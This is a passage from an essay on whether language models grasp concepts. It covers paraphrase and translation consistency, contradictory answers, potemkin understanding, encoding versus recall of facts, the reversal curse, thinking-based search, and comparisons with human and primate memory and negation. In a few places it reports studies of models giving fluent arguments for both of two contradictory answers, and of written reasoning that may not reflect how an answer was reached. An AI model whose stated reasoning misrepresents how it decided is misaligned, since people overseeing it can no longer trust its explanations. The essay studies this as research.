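Translating a question changes its words but keeps its meaning, so a system that understands the meaning should give the same answer in English and in German. Ohmer and colleagues (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested for this, which they call *multisense consistency* after Frege's notion of sense. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was not fully consistent.

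A model's training data may mention a small-town Spanish politician only in Spanish. If the model can't name the politician's mother when asked in English, it lacks a link between the Spanish text and the English question. As with the reversal curse, this failure would not show that the model lacks the concept *mother*, particularly if it answers English questions about other mothers.

Translation also changes meanings more often than rewording does. Swedish has one word for a father's brother and another for a mother's brother, so someone translating "Who is Tom's uncle?" into Swedish must pick one or ask about both. A model that names a different man in each language may be correctly answering two different questions.

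If a model gives conflicting answers about a well-known fact in languages it handles well, the conflict is harder to attribute to poor language skills or ignorance of the fact. It would suggest that the model stores the fact separately for each language but, as with Kripke's Pierre, even this wouldn't show that the model lacks the concepts.

### Is X bigger than Y?

Two questions can be logically related without being paraphrases. For example, the answers to "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" cannot both be yes, and they can both be no only if X and Y are the same size. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models such questions separately and found that some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both.

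In one study, commercial models gave contradictory answers to logically equivalent questions at rates of up to 13 per cent. The rate was much lower for two models from early 2025 that think before answering, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The models also gave seemingly coherent arguments for both contradictory answers.

On an inferential-role view, this is the most worrying kind of inconsistency so far. Part of grasping *bigger* is accepting that if A is bigger than B, then B isn't bigger than A, and someone who argued for both claims at once would seem not to grasp the concept. But the models answered the two questions separately, so they never had to justify both answers together. Arcuschin and colleagues present preliminary evidence for another explanation, that models are biased towards yes or towards no.

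A simple model shows how such a bias could produce contradictions. Let e be the strength of the evidence that X is bigger, with a negative value if the evidence favours Y, and let b be a bias towards yes. The model says yes to the first question if e + b > 0, and yes to the second if −e + b > 0. Both conditions hold exactly when

−b < e < b

The model then contradicts itself only when the evidence is weak compared with the bias. With weak evidence about which of two rivers is longer, it answers yes whichever river is named first, but it answers correctly about an elephant and a mouse. The evidence pushes its answers in the right direction in both cases, so it could still have a sound concept of *bigger*.

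If this explanation is right, contradictions should be most common for things that are close in size or little known, and should almost disappear when the prompt gives the sizes. The model should also say yes too often when asked whether X is *smaller* than Y. If it contradicted itself about two rivers even when the prompt gave their lengths, a bias towards yes would have to be very strong to explain it, and a defective grasp of *bigger* would become more likely. Asking "Which is bigger, X or Y?" removes the bias towards yes, though a model may then favour whichever option comes first.

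If a bias determined a model's answer, the argument the model wrote for it came afterwards and doesn't show how the model reached it. A fluent explanation of why one river is longer than another is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept *longer* in deciding.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can also state a definition correctly but fail to follow it. It might explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, then write one with six syllables in the last line. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They describe it as an "overlooked but pervasive category of failure". They argue that models can correctly answer *keystone questions*, which we would normally use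 to test whether a person understands a concept, without understanding the concept themselves.

This bears on concepts more directly than most rewording tests do, because both tasks involve the same concept and neither requires an obscure fact. The philosophical accounts also suggest that the result for using a concept should count for more than the result for defining it. None of them requires a thinker to be able to define a concept, and most people who have the concept *mother* would struggle to give a definition that covers adoption and surrogacy. Peacocke and the inferential-role theorists care about what a thinker does with a concept, and a definition could simply be memorised, like the parrot's "red".

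A model can misapply a concept it has, because using a concept usually takes other abilities too. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to count syllables, but it receives text as tokens that often don't match syllables. If it can't count the syllables in "Catalina", it will write bad haiku however well it understands the form. Better test questions can be answered from the concept's definition and the information in the prompt, such as whether one described character is another's aunt.

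Scoring such a test takes as much care as scoring paraphrases. A model that guesses whether a poem is a haiku will be right half the time. An error rate of 25 per cent is therefore halfway between perfect performance and guessing, and a researcher who rescales errors so that guessing counts as 100 per cent could report the same result as 50 per cent. When a model writes examples, somebody has to judge them, and borderline cases can look like failures.

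### When does an inconsistency count against a concept?

Any change to a prompt may change a model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't show which part of the change was responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they kept the gender and only reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1 per cent of its answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the changed answers don't show that the model is biased by gender.

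If a tester replaces "mother" with "the woman who gave birth to" and 14 per cent of a model's answers change, the tester can conclude little about the model's concept of *mother* without also rewording a part of the question that doesn't mention mothers. A claim about that concept would need answers to change more often when the rewording involves *mother* than when it doesn't, and the changes should occur across many families.

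In ParaRel, BERT-large was 92 per cent consistent across paraphrases about capitals but only 44 per cent consistent about who owns what. The gap may reflect fewer learned facts about ownership rather than a poorer grasp of *owner* than of *capital*. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answer can easily change with the wording. BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one wording (65.2 per cent) than on the others (48.1 per cent), and accuracy and consistency rose together across relations.

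Supplying the facts would separate these explanations. If the model is given a short story that identifies each shop's owner and still gives different answers to "Who owns the bakery?" and "Whose bakery is it?", missing knowledge can't explain the difference. The test would still need the comparison with repeated answers and a check that the model accepts the two questions as equivalent. If it treats them as different questions and can explain the difference, it might have a slightly different concept of ownership from ours. If it accepts that they are equivalent but keeps answering them differently, it is failing to use that equivalence.

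Most of the measurements on newer models don't meet these conditions, because they mix many concepts and rely on facts from training or on multi-step calculation. They are good evidence that an answer often depends on the wording, but much weaker evidence about whether any particular concept is missing.

### Does training for consistency teach more than uniform answers?

A developer can train a model directly to give equivalent questions the same answer. Elazar and colleagues did this with a smaller version of BERT. Let Qₙ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to wording n. They added a penalty for every pair of wordings of the same fact:

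penalty = KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)

KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty is zero when the two wordings produce identical probabilities. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, or even on whether different television series get different answers, so a model could avoid the penalty by always naming the same network.

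To prevent this, Elazar and colleagues combined the penalty with ordinary blank-filling on the same sentences. They trained on only three relations and tested on 25 others. The table gives the averages over those 25.

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Blank-filling only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
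| Blank-filling and penalty | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Penalty only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

Training with the penalty alone produced by far the most consistent model, but that model was less accurate than a program that ignores the subject of the question. It had learned to give uniform answers and lost knowledge in the process. Some of the training on negated questions failed in the same way.

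With both kinds of training, the model became more consistent and slightly more accurate on relations it had not trained on, so it can't merely have memorised which answers to repeat. The gains were modest, however, and nearly half of the improvement in consistency came from blank-filling alone. They also didn't carry over to reading comprehension, where the trained model did no better than the original on reworded questions.

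Later work on larger models needs the same safeguard. *RoParQ* (2025), which covers training for robustness to paraphrased questions, measures consistency as

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

where the standard deviation describes how much the model's accuracy on a question varies across paraphrases. Halving the variation adds one point to the score. A model that is wrong under every wording has no variation at all, so its score would be infinitely high. A rise in XParaCon is good news only if accuracy holds up, and if the model still gives different answers to questions that differ in meaning.

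## Is the knowledge missing, or only out of reach?

Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics in 1965. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows its grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the distinction to models, and its examples include a test of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the format the test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

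Tests often require abilities they aren't meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls these *auxiliary task demands*. For example, a letter puzzle about analogies may also require counting, which is trivial for people but may not be for models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding tests lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters or less training.

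Any failure could be excused by claiming that the model has the knowledge but can't reach it, so that claim needs evidence. The obvious test is to remove an obstacle and see whether the model then succeeds. Blocking a shortcut in a model's later layers improved its answers to prompts with "not". But the change must not supply what the model may lack. A pupil who can't name the capital of Mongolia but picks Ulaanbaatar from a list of four cities has shown some knowledge, though much less if the other three are Paris, Rome and Madrid.

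*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance is how it behaves when prompted. By this standard, the reversal curse in GPT-3 was a failure of competence, because, given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. But the same model was highly competent in the forward direction, from name to description. The dispute is over whether that forward knowledge already includes the reverse, in a form that other tests could reveal.

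### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate failures of encoding from failures of recall in 13 models, including commercial ones whose parameters outsiders can't inspect. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten test items for each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again.

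Two of the items test encoding. One gives the model the article's text up to "along with bassist" and has it continue. The other gives nearly the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Four items test knowledge without showing the article. Two of them ask for the bassist's name, in different wordings, and two ask which band he formed with the three others. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

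Each model answered every item eight times with thinking and eight times without. Its grade on an item was

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

with partial answers and refusals left out. A fact counts as *encoded* if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding items, and as *known* if it is above 0.5 on all four knowledge items. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without thinking, so that a model can't pass by working the answer out. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, which might have favoured Google's own models, but a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

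The table divides the encoded facts into those a model recalled without thinking, those it recalled only with thinking, and those it did not recall either way. All figures are percentages of the facts tested.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
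| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 therefore encoded but failed to recall between 26 and 34 per cent of the facts. (The paper's introduction says 25 to 33 per cent.) Larger Gemma models encoded many more facts, but the share they encoded and failed to recall stayed at about 30 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models have encoded nearly all the facts and that the main problem is recalling them.

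Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact needs only one success in two to count as encoded, but four in four to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each item, whether or not it had the article in front of it, and that the items were independent. Then

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%  
known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

and a third of the facts would look like failures of recall, although recall was no harder than encoding. Real items about the same fact are not independent, so this overstates the effect. But the actual figures for GPT-5, 95 and 62 per cent, aren't far from these.

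The same problem affects the finding that rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. The recall gap is about four times as wide as the encoding gap, but under the simple assumptions above, these encoding rates would mean that the model knew only about 75 and 34 per cent of the facts. A fairer test would compare the question asked after the article's text with the same question asked alone, using one pass mark for both.

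Some facts are surely encoded but hard to recall, since a model that completes the article and then misses a plain forward question has the answer somewhere in its parameters. But the approach Calderon and colleagues use, which they call "encoding-via-memorization", doesn't show that a model could use the fact except to complete the article. The models were given a median of 100 words of the article, so a model might succeed by continuing a text it had memorised, as GPT-4 could with sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*.

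### Forward and reverse questions

The comparison between directions doesn't have this flaw, because a model had to answer two questions in each direction. On the facts they had encoded, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the reverse direction, and GPT-5 did worse by about nine points.

However, direction accounts for only some of the failures. Of the facts the larger models didn't know, they missed only a reverse question on 40 to 50 per cent, questions in both directions on 15 to 30 per cent, and only a forward question on the rest, which was at least a fifth. A model that knew only the forward direction could not produce that last result, so some of these facts must be available in reverse, perhaps because the training text stated them both ways.

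Some reverse questions can also be answered without reversing the fact. One forward question asks where the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered, and the answer is the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so the reverse question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* did. A model could answer from what it knows about Cortellesi without connecting the festival to the film. The reverse scores may therefore slightly overstate how well models can reverse facts.

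Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but these tests compared the overall distribution of right and wrong answers. Like average accuracy, that distribution can stay the same while individual answers change, so the result does not contradict the evidence that rewording a question often changes the answer.

### Can a model recognise an answer it can't recall?

Reverse questions were no longer harder when the models could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues reason that models without the two-way association should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that models with the reversal curse have learned the association but fail to recall it.

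That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can pass using the forward association alone. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson comes with four bands as options: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has learned to go from Love and Money to Paterson can start from each band in turn and see which one leads to him. It never has to get from Paterson to the band, because the band's name is already in the prompt. (This example is easier still, since the question mentions Friends Again as the other members' former band, which all but rules it out.)

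Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of this explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, although they draw a different conclusion from their results. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, some always introduced by name and others always by description. They then tested the models in both directions with open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows three of the models. The open scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply. On multiple choice, guessing would score about 25 per cent.

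| Model and order in training | Open: give description | Open: give name | Choice: pick description | Choice: pick name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B, name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, description first | 5.7 | 91.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
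| Mistral 7B, description first | 5.8 | 94.2 | 24.2 | 22.3 |

After name-first training, the models could pick the right name for a description on multiple choice, but they could almost never produce it themselves. After description-first training, they did little better than chance on multiple choice in both directions, even when they could produce the answer without any options. For instance, when Llama 2 13B was asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" and given no options, it correctly answered Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to choose from four names that included his, it picked Xavier Pendleton.

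Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. They had the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and a name was the subject of that fact 70 to 100 per cent of the time. In the example above, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece. A model that starts from names must have learned to go from names to descriptions, and only name-first training teaches that. The bias persisted after 20 rounds of training instead of three, and practice on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

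Lin and colleagues take the success after name-first training as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B are equivalent. They consider the objection that a model might just pick the name that occurred most often with the description, and reply that this should also have worked after description-first training. That is a good argument against simple co-occurrence, but it is an equally good argument against a two-way association, which should also have worked after training in either order. A one-way link from name to description, which the model can use once it is given a name, fits all the results in the table.

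Earlier results are consistent with this. Berglund and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did not assign higher probability to the right name than to wrong ones when the names weren't in the prompt. The experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model needs to read the candidates and work forwards from them to recognise the right one.

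This weakens the access reading of Calderon and colleagues' results on reversal. Their definition of "encoded" depends entirely on forward completion. They didn't write an encoding item for the reverse direction because the article's text often contains the answer, usually as the page title. The gap between forward and reverse questions remains when they include facts that aren't encoded, which deals with the worry that they selected facts favourable to forward questions. But this doesn't show that a model has encoded anything that leads from Paterson to his band, so the reverse fact may be missing rather than out of reach.

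One could test this on the Gemma models in their study, since anyone can read the probabilities those models assign. A researcher could ask a model which band Paterson formed, without listing any options, and compare the probability of "Love and Money" with those of the three wrong bands. If the right answer were more probable than the wrong ones for many facts that the model never answered correctly, the model would have learned some association in reverse, but one too weak to produce the answer.

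### What thinking recovers

A model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* lists such limits as another reason a model may fail at something it is able to do. Thinking before answering allows more computation. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not known directly, and less than 20 per cent of those that weren't encoded. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

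Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let a model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find a fact it has stored. Variety can't explain the gains in models trained to think, because those models became more consistently right. It may explain the results for the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, since they were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. Of the other two explanations, Calderon and colleagues prefer recall, because the facts are simple and take no chain of inference, and because thinking helped mainly with encoded facts.

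A fourth possibility, for reverse questions, is that the model proposes a band, recalls its members, and tries another band if Paterson isn't among them. This search would also help mainly with encoded facts, since the check relies on the forward fact, and it would make answers more consistent. It would help most with reverse questions, where the gains were largest. We can't tell from the scores whether a model is searching this way or recalling a reverse link. Search is a less natural explanation of the 12-point gain on forward questions, so thinking probably helps in more than one way.

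In their work on masked diffusion models, Jeon and colleagues write that reasoning methods can help a model use evidence that is already available, but don't guarantee that it can retrieve a fact from its parameters when the question is reversed.

### Searching for a free-diver

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts. They then trained it to think about those facts, first on a few examples written by another model and then by rewarding correct answers.

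In one set of facts, adapted from Lampinen and colleagues' invented world of categories, some reversed questions could also be answered by using related facts. Thinking helped a great deal on these questions. On questions that combined two stated facts, the model did about as well as one that had all the documents in its prompt, even for a second set of categories on which it had never practised thinking.

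In *strict* reversals, the model must get from B to A using only "A is B". On the second set of categories, thinking still did better than both ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with added reversed statements, but it did much worse than having the documents in the prompt, where reversal is usually easy. Results were similar for the invented celebrities. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed even with 16 attempts per question. With thinking, it sometimes succeeded, and more attempts helped, but its success rate on a single attempt was low.

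An example of the model's thinking shows how it succeeded. The model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It started with Cassidy Hammond, recalled that this was the architect of a floating city, and rejected the name. It then tried Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and Maxwell Alderwood, a mystery writer. After rejecting 22 people, some of them more than once, it came to Dominic Mullins, recalled that he was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, and accepted him. It checked several more people, including another free-diver, before giving his name.

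Every fact in this search runs from a name to a description, as in the training text. Nothing in the question led the model to Mullins. If it had learned a reverse link from the description to his name, it would have had little reason to go through two dozen architects, writers and chefs. A written train of thought doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but other results fit this one. More attempts should help a model that searches, since each may turn up different names, and they did.

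Chaudhry and colleagues also prepared the model to search by including training items in which it had to produce one of the 120 celebrities' names at random, so that it could propose them. They described a "guess and verify" approach to the model that wrote the example thinking, and told it to recall only facts whose subject was the thing it was currently thinking about. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to search its memory in this way, but not that commercial models do so unprompted.

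Search is fragile because a model must avoid accepting any wrong name before it reaches the right one. Suppose it goes through N names in random order and stops at the first that seems to fit. If it accepts the right name with probability v and each wrong name with probability f, its chance of success is

(v / N) × [1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)^(N−1)]

With 120 names, v = 0.9 and f = 0, the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If f is only 0.02, its success rate falls to about 34 per cent. Errors of this kind are easy to find in the example. The model credited both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley with the same mystery series, and two archaeologists with finding the same ancient city. (Some slips may be imitation, since the example thinking deliberately included false memories followed by corrections.)

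The number of candidates matters too. A model can run through 120 celebrities, but not the 100,000 people in the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used. As Chaudhry and colleagues note, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not find a person from the details even when they reasoned step by step. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son contains no clue that he is an actor, so a model that knows nothing else about her has millions of men to consider.

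### Does it matter that the model searches?

Whether a model reasons before it answers matters a great deal for judging what it has stored. A correct answer after reasoning shows that the forward fact is in the parameters and that the model can use it to answer a reverse question. It doesn't show that the model has stored a reverse link, let alone that one internal state underlies both directions.

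It matters much less for the question of concepts. Someone who can't say straight away which of her friends was born in Leeds may go through them one by one, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what being born somewhere is. Her search relies on that knowledge, because she has to see that "Anna was born in Leeds" answers the question "Who was born in Leeds?", which is the step from "A is B" to "B is A". The model took the same step when it recalled what Mullins had done, wrote it out in its thinking, and gave his name. The search supplied only the premise for this step, which is the kind of inference that Peacocke and the inferential-role theorists care about.

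However, the celebrities are a weak test of that inference. The description the model recalled for Mullins repeated the question almost word for word, so the model could have accepted him by matching text. A harder test would be to teach a model who many invented people's mothers are, then ask for one mother's son. A model that searched would recall "Daniel's mother is Ruth" and have to infer that Daniel is Ruth's son, though the recalled sentence doesn't contain the word "son". It would also have to reject Ruth's daughters, whose mother is also Ruth. If it did this reliably for new families, being slow to find Daniel would be no reason to deny that it had the concept *mother*.

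## Do people pass the same tests?

If people who plainly have the concept *mother* also fail a test, failing it can't by itself show that a thinker lacks the concept. But people may fail less often than models, or be able to correct themselves after a moment's thought. If so, their failures would give us less reason to discount the models' failures.

### Lists and pairs of words

Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet and poems more slowly backwards than forwards. People also favor the forward direction when they can recall a list of words in any order. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reports that after recalling one word, they are about twice as likely to recall the word that followed it in the list as the word before it. GPT-4's trouble naming the preceding sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* may be a similar effect, and nobody would take such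 trouble in a person to show that they don't understand the words.

Pairs of words are a closer match for "A is B", and psychologists have long disagreed about how people remember them. On the *independent associations* view, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, someone who studies the pair "absence–hollow" forms one link from "absence" to "hollow" and another from "hollow" to "absence", and one can be strong while the other is weak. On the *associative symmetry* view, which Gestalt psychologists defended, she combines the two words into a single unit, and either word can bring back both.

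Kahana states the difference with a simple mathematical model of memory. Lists of numbers a and b represent the two words, and a table W stores all the pairs:

W = Σ (γ_f · b aᵀ + γ_b · a bᵀ)

The weights γ_f and γ_b are the strengths of the forward and backward links, and they can vary from pair to pair. If the words' lists are perpendicular and of length 1, multiplying W by a gives γ_f · b, the second word's list scaled by the strength of the forward link. Multiplying W by b gives γ_b · a. If γ_b is zero, the model can't recall the first word from the second, much like GPT-3 after fine-tuning. Associative symmetry implies that the two weights are equal for every pair, while the independent view lets them vary separately.

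Most experiments have found that people recall pairs of ordinary words equally well in both directions. This doesn't settle whether a pair is stored as one link or two, because two separate links could be equally strong on average. Kahana therefore checked whether people who remember a pair in one direction also remember the same pair in the other. He showed 15 students lists of 12 noun pairs. Each pair appeared one, three or five times, for two seconds each time. After a distracting task, he tested the students on every pair twice, either in the same direction both times or once in each direction.

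On the first test, the students recalled 56.9 per cent of the words forwards and 56.5 per cent backwards. To compare the two tests, Kahana used a measure called Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of pairs that a student recalled on both tests, b the number she recalled on only the first, c the number she recalled on only the second, and d the number she missed on both. Q is 0 if success on one test is unrelated to success on the other, and at most 1. It averaged 0.88 when the direction stayed the same and 0.91 when it changed. Some of this agreement would arise anyway, because students pay more attention to some pairs than to others. But that should affect both conditions, and if the links were independent, Q should still have been lower when the direction changed.

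Kahana concludes that the evidence favours symmetry, at least for pairs of meaningful words. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people were better in the forward direction once they studied triples instead of pairs. Pairs of related words may behave differently too. In the two experiments in *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory*, people studied 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs, then took up to eight rounds of tests. For the related pairs, the forward and backward links could change separately. An article for the Psychonomic Society, *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"*, describes the same idea, that people can strengthen each direction to a different degree.

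If that is right, people may store some pairs as two entries, as some language models seem to do with facts. Nobody would conclude from this that people lack the concept *cheese*.

People sometimes recall word pairs better in one direction than the other. In *anticipation learning*, a person repeatedly sees the first word of a pair and has to produce the second. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that this makes the second word easier to produce in general, which makes forward recall look better. Leonard Horowitz and colleagues later found that recall became symmetric when each word had also served in the opposite role in other pairs. Next-token prediction is a kind of anticipation learning, and researchers have found a similar bias in models, which tend to answer with names they were trained to produce. In people, however, the difference between forward and backward recall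 is typically less than 10 per cent.

### Which animals reverse what they learn?

Murray Sidman, an American psychologist, proposed a test of whether a learner treats a sign and the thing it stands for as equivalent. Suppose the learner has been taught to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B. She passes if, without more teaching, she can match each item to itself, choose A when shown B, and choose C when shown A. Sidman called these abilities *reflexivity*, *symmetry* and *transitivity*, and called the whole pattern *stimulus equivalence*. The reversal curse resembles a failure of symmetry. Some small models also fail to go directly from A to C after learning to go from A to B and from B to C.

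People usually pass the symmetry test, which other animals often fail. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 20 baboons learned to pair shapes with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When the order was reversed, they scored 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then learned the reversed pairs slightly faster if these matched the originals, so they may have learned a little about the reverse direction.

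An animal might grasp the reverse pairing but fail to show it, for instance because it isn't paying attention. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues therefore looked for signs of surprise in the brain, which appear without the subject having to respond. They showed 31 people and two macaque monkeys four pairs, each made up of an object and a nonsense word. Two of the pairs always began with the object and two with the word, so neither order was strange. Training took three days, with 24 short trials a day. In the scanner, the researchers then broke the pairings on some trials, in either the trained or the reversed order.

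People's brains responded more strongly to broken pairings in both orders, with no significant difference between the orders. The monkeys needed about 960 further trials per pair before they showed any surprise, and then only in the trained order. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the nonsense words with abstract shapes and gave the monkeys rewards that depended on the object. Three monkeys learned after three days, but still only in one direction. People who took the same test rated the correct reversed pairs as nearly as familiar as the trained ones, although they had seen the reversed pairs far less often.

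The study included only four monkeys, and the adults had a lifetime of practice with words and other symbols. But van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which infants of four to five months also reversed such pairings, so practice probably isn't the whole explanation. Some animals have reversed pairings too, including a California sea lion and a beluga whale, though extensive training in both directions may have taught them to reverse new pairs.

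These results give critics of language models their best argument from human evidence. People learned arbitrary pairs in one order, remembered them the next day and reversed them without being taught to, whereas GPT-3 failed to reverse what it had learned about invented celebrities. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues consider reversibility necessary for genuine symbols, because a word has to lead to its meaning and the meaning back to the word. If they are right, a model that can't reverse the link between a word and what it stands for would not be using the word as a genuine symbol.

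The argument doesn't carry over easily to facts about people, though. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" isn't a symbol for Tom Cruise, and a model may connect the word "mother" with its meaning in both directions while failing to reverse a particular fact about a mother. The monkeys' results also don't show that they have no concept of the toys in the pictures. Most of the comparison is also about what a learner stores. Many language models that can't reverse a fact from training can reverse it when it is in the prompt, and the monkey experiments have no equivalent test.

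Reversing may not always be the right response, either. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues point out that if A repeatedly comes before B, that doesn't mean A is present whenever B is. Inferring A from B may be a reasonable guess, but people seem to do it whether or not they have grounds for it. A person with this habit would correctly reverse "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", but might also wrongly infer from "Fido is a dog" that any dog is Fido.

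### "A sparrow is not a vehicle"

Some evidence suggests that people, too, at first process a negated sentence as if the "not" weren't there. The evidence comes from the *N400*, a change in scalp voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is hard to fit with the words before it, like "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks".

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, had people judge simple sentences as true or false while electrodes recorded this response. Among sentences without "not", the response was larger for false ones, such as "A sparrow is a vehicle". Among sentences with "not", it was larger for true ones, such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". The early response therefore followed the poor match between "sparrow" and "vehicle", not the truth of the sentence. Fischler and colleagues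 concluded that people first understand the statement without the negation and only then deny it.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the sentences were the problem, because people normally deny what somebody might believe, and nobody believes that sparrows are vehicles. They compared natural denials, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with pointless ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". A separate group rated both kinds as true, but gave the natural ones 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness and the pointless ones 1.93.

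The main experiment used recordings from 24 students, who read the sentences word by word without judging them. In natural denials, a false word ("scuba-diving isn't very *safe*") produced a larger N400 than a true one, by about as much as in sentences without "not". In pointless denials, true and false words produced similar responses. "Not" can therefore affect the earliest stages of understanding when there is a reason to use it.

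Researchers still disagree about when "not" affects the N400. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues (2008) showed people a sentence and then a picture. "Not" affected the N400 only when the picture appeared a second and a half after the sentence. In *Informative Use of Negation*, researchers at the University of Delaware had people guess the meanings of made-up words, a task in which "not" is highly informative, but it still left the N400 unchanged. But in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, Farshchi (2026) reports that after a description of a patient deeply asleep, "the patient was not asleep" produces a larger N400 than "the patient was not awake". That result is preliminary and comes from 15 people.

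Whichever side is right, people may respond first to the association between the words, but they usually judge the sentence correctly when they have time to think. In Nieuwland and Kuperberg's rating study, people gave even the pointless denials an average truth rating of 4.77 out of 5 when they were true and 1.25 when they were false. The researchers had dropped sentences that people misjudged, so these averages make people look somewhat more accurate than they were. Llama seems to fail in the opposite order, with the association coming back after "not" has had its effect.

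The human results also suggest a better test for models, which would check whether they make fewer errors on natural denials than on odd questions about the same topics, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

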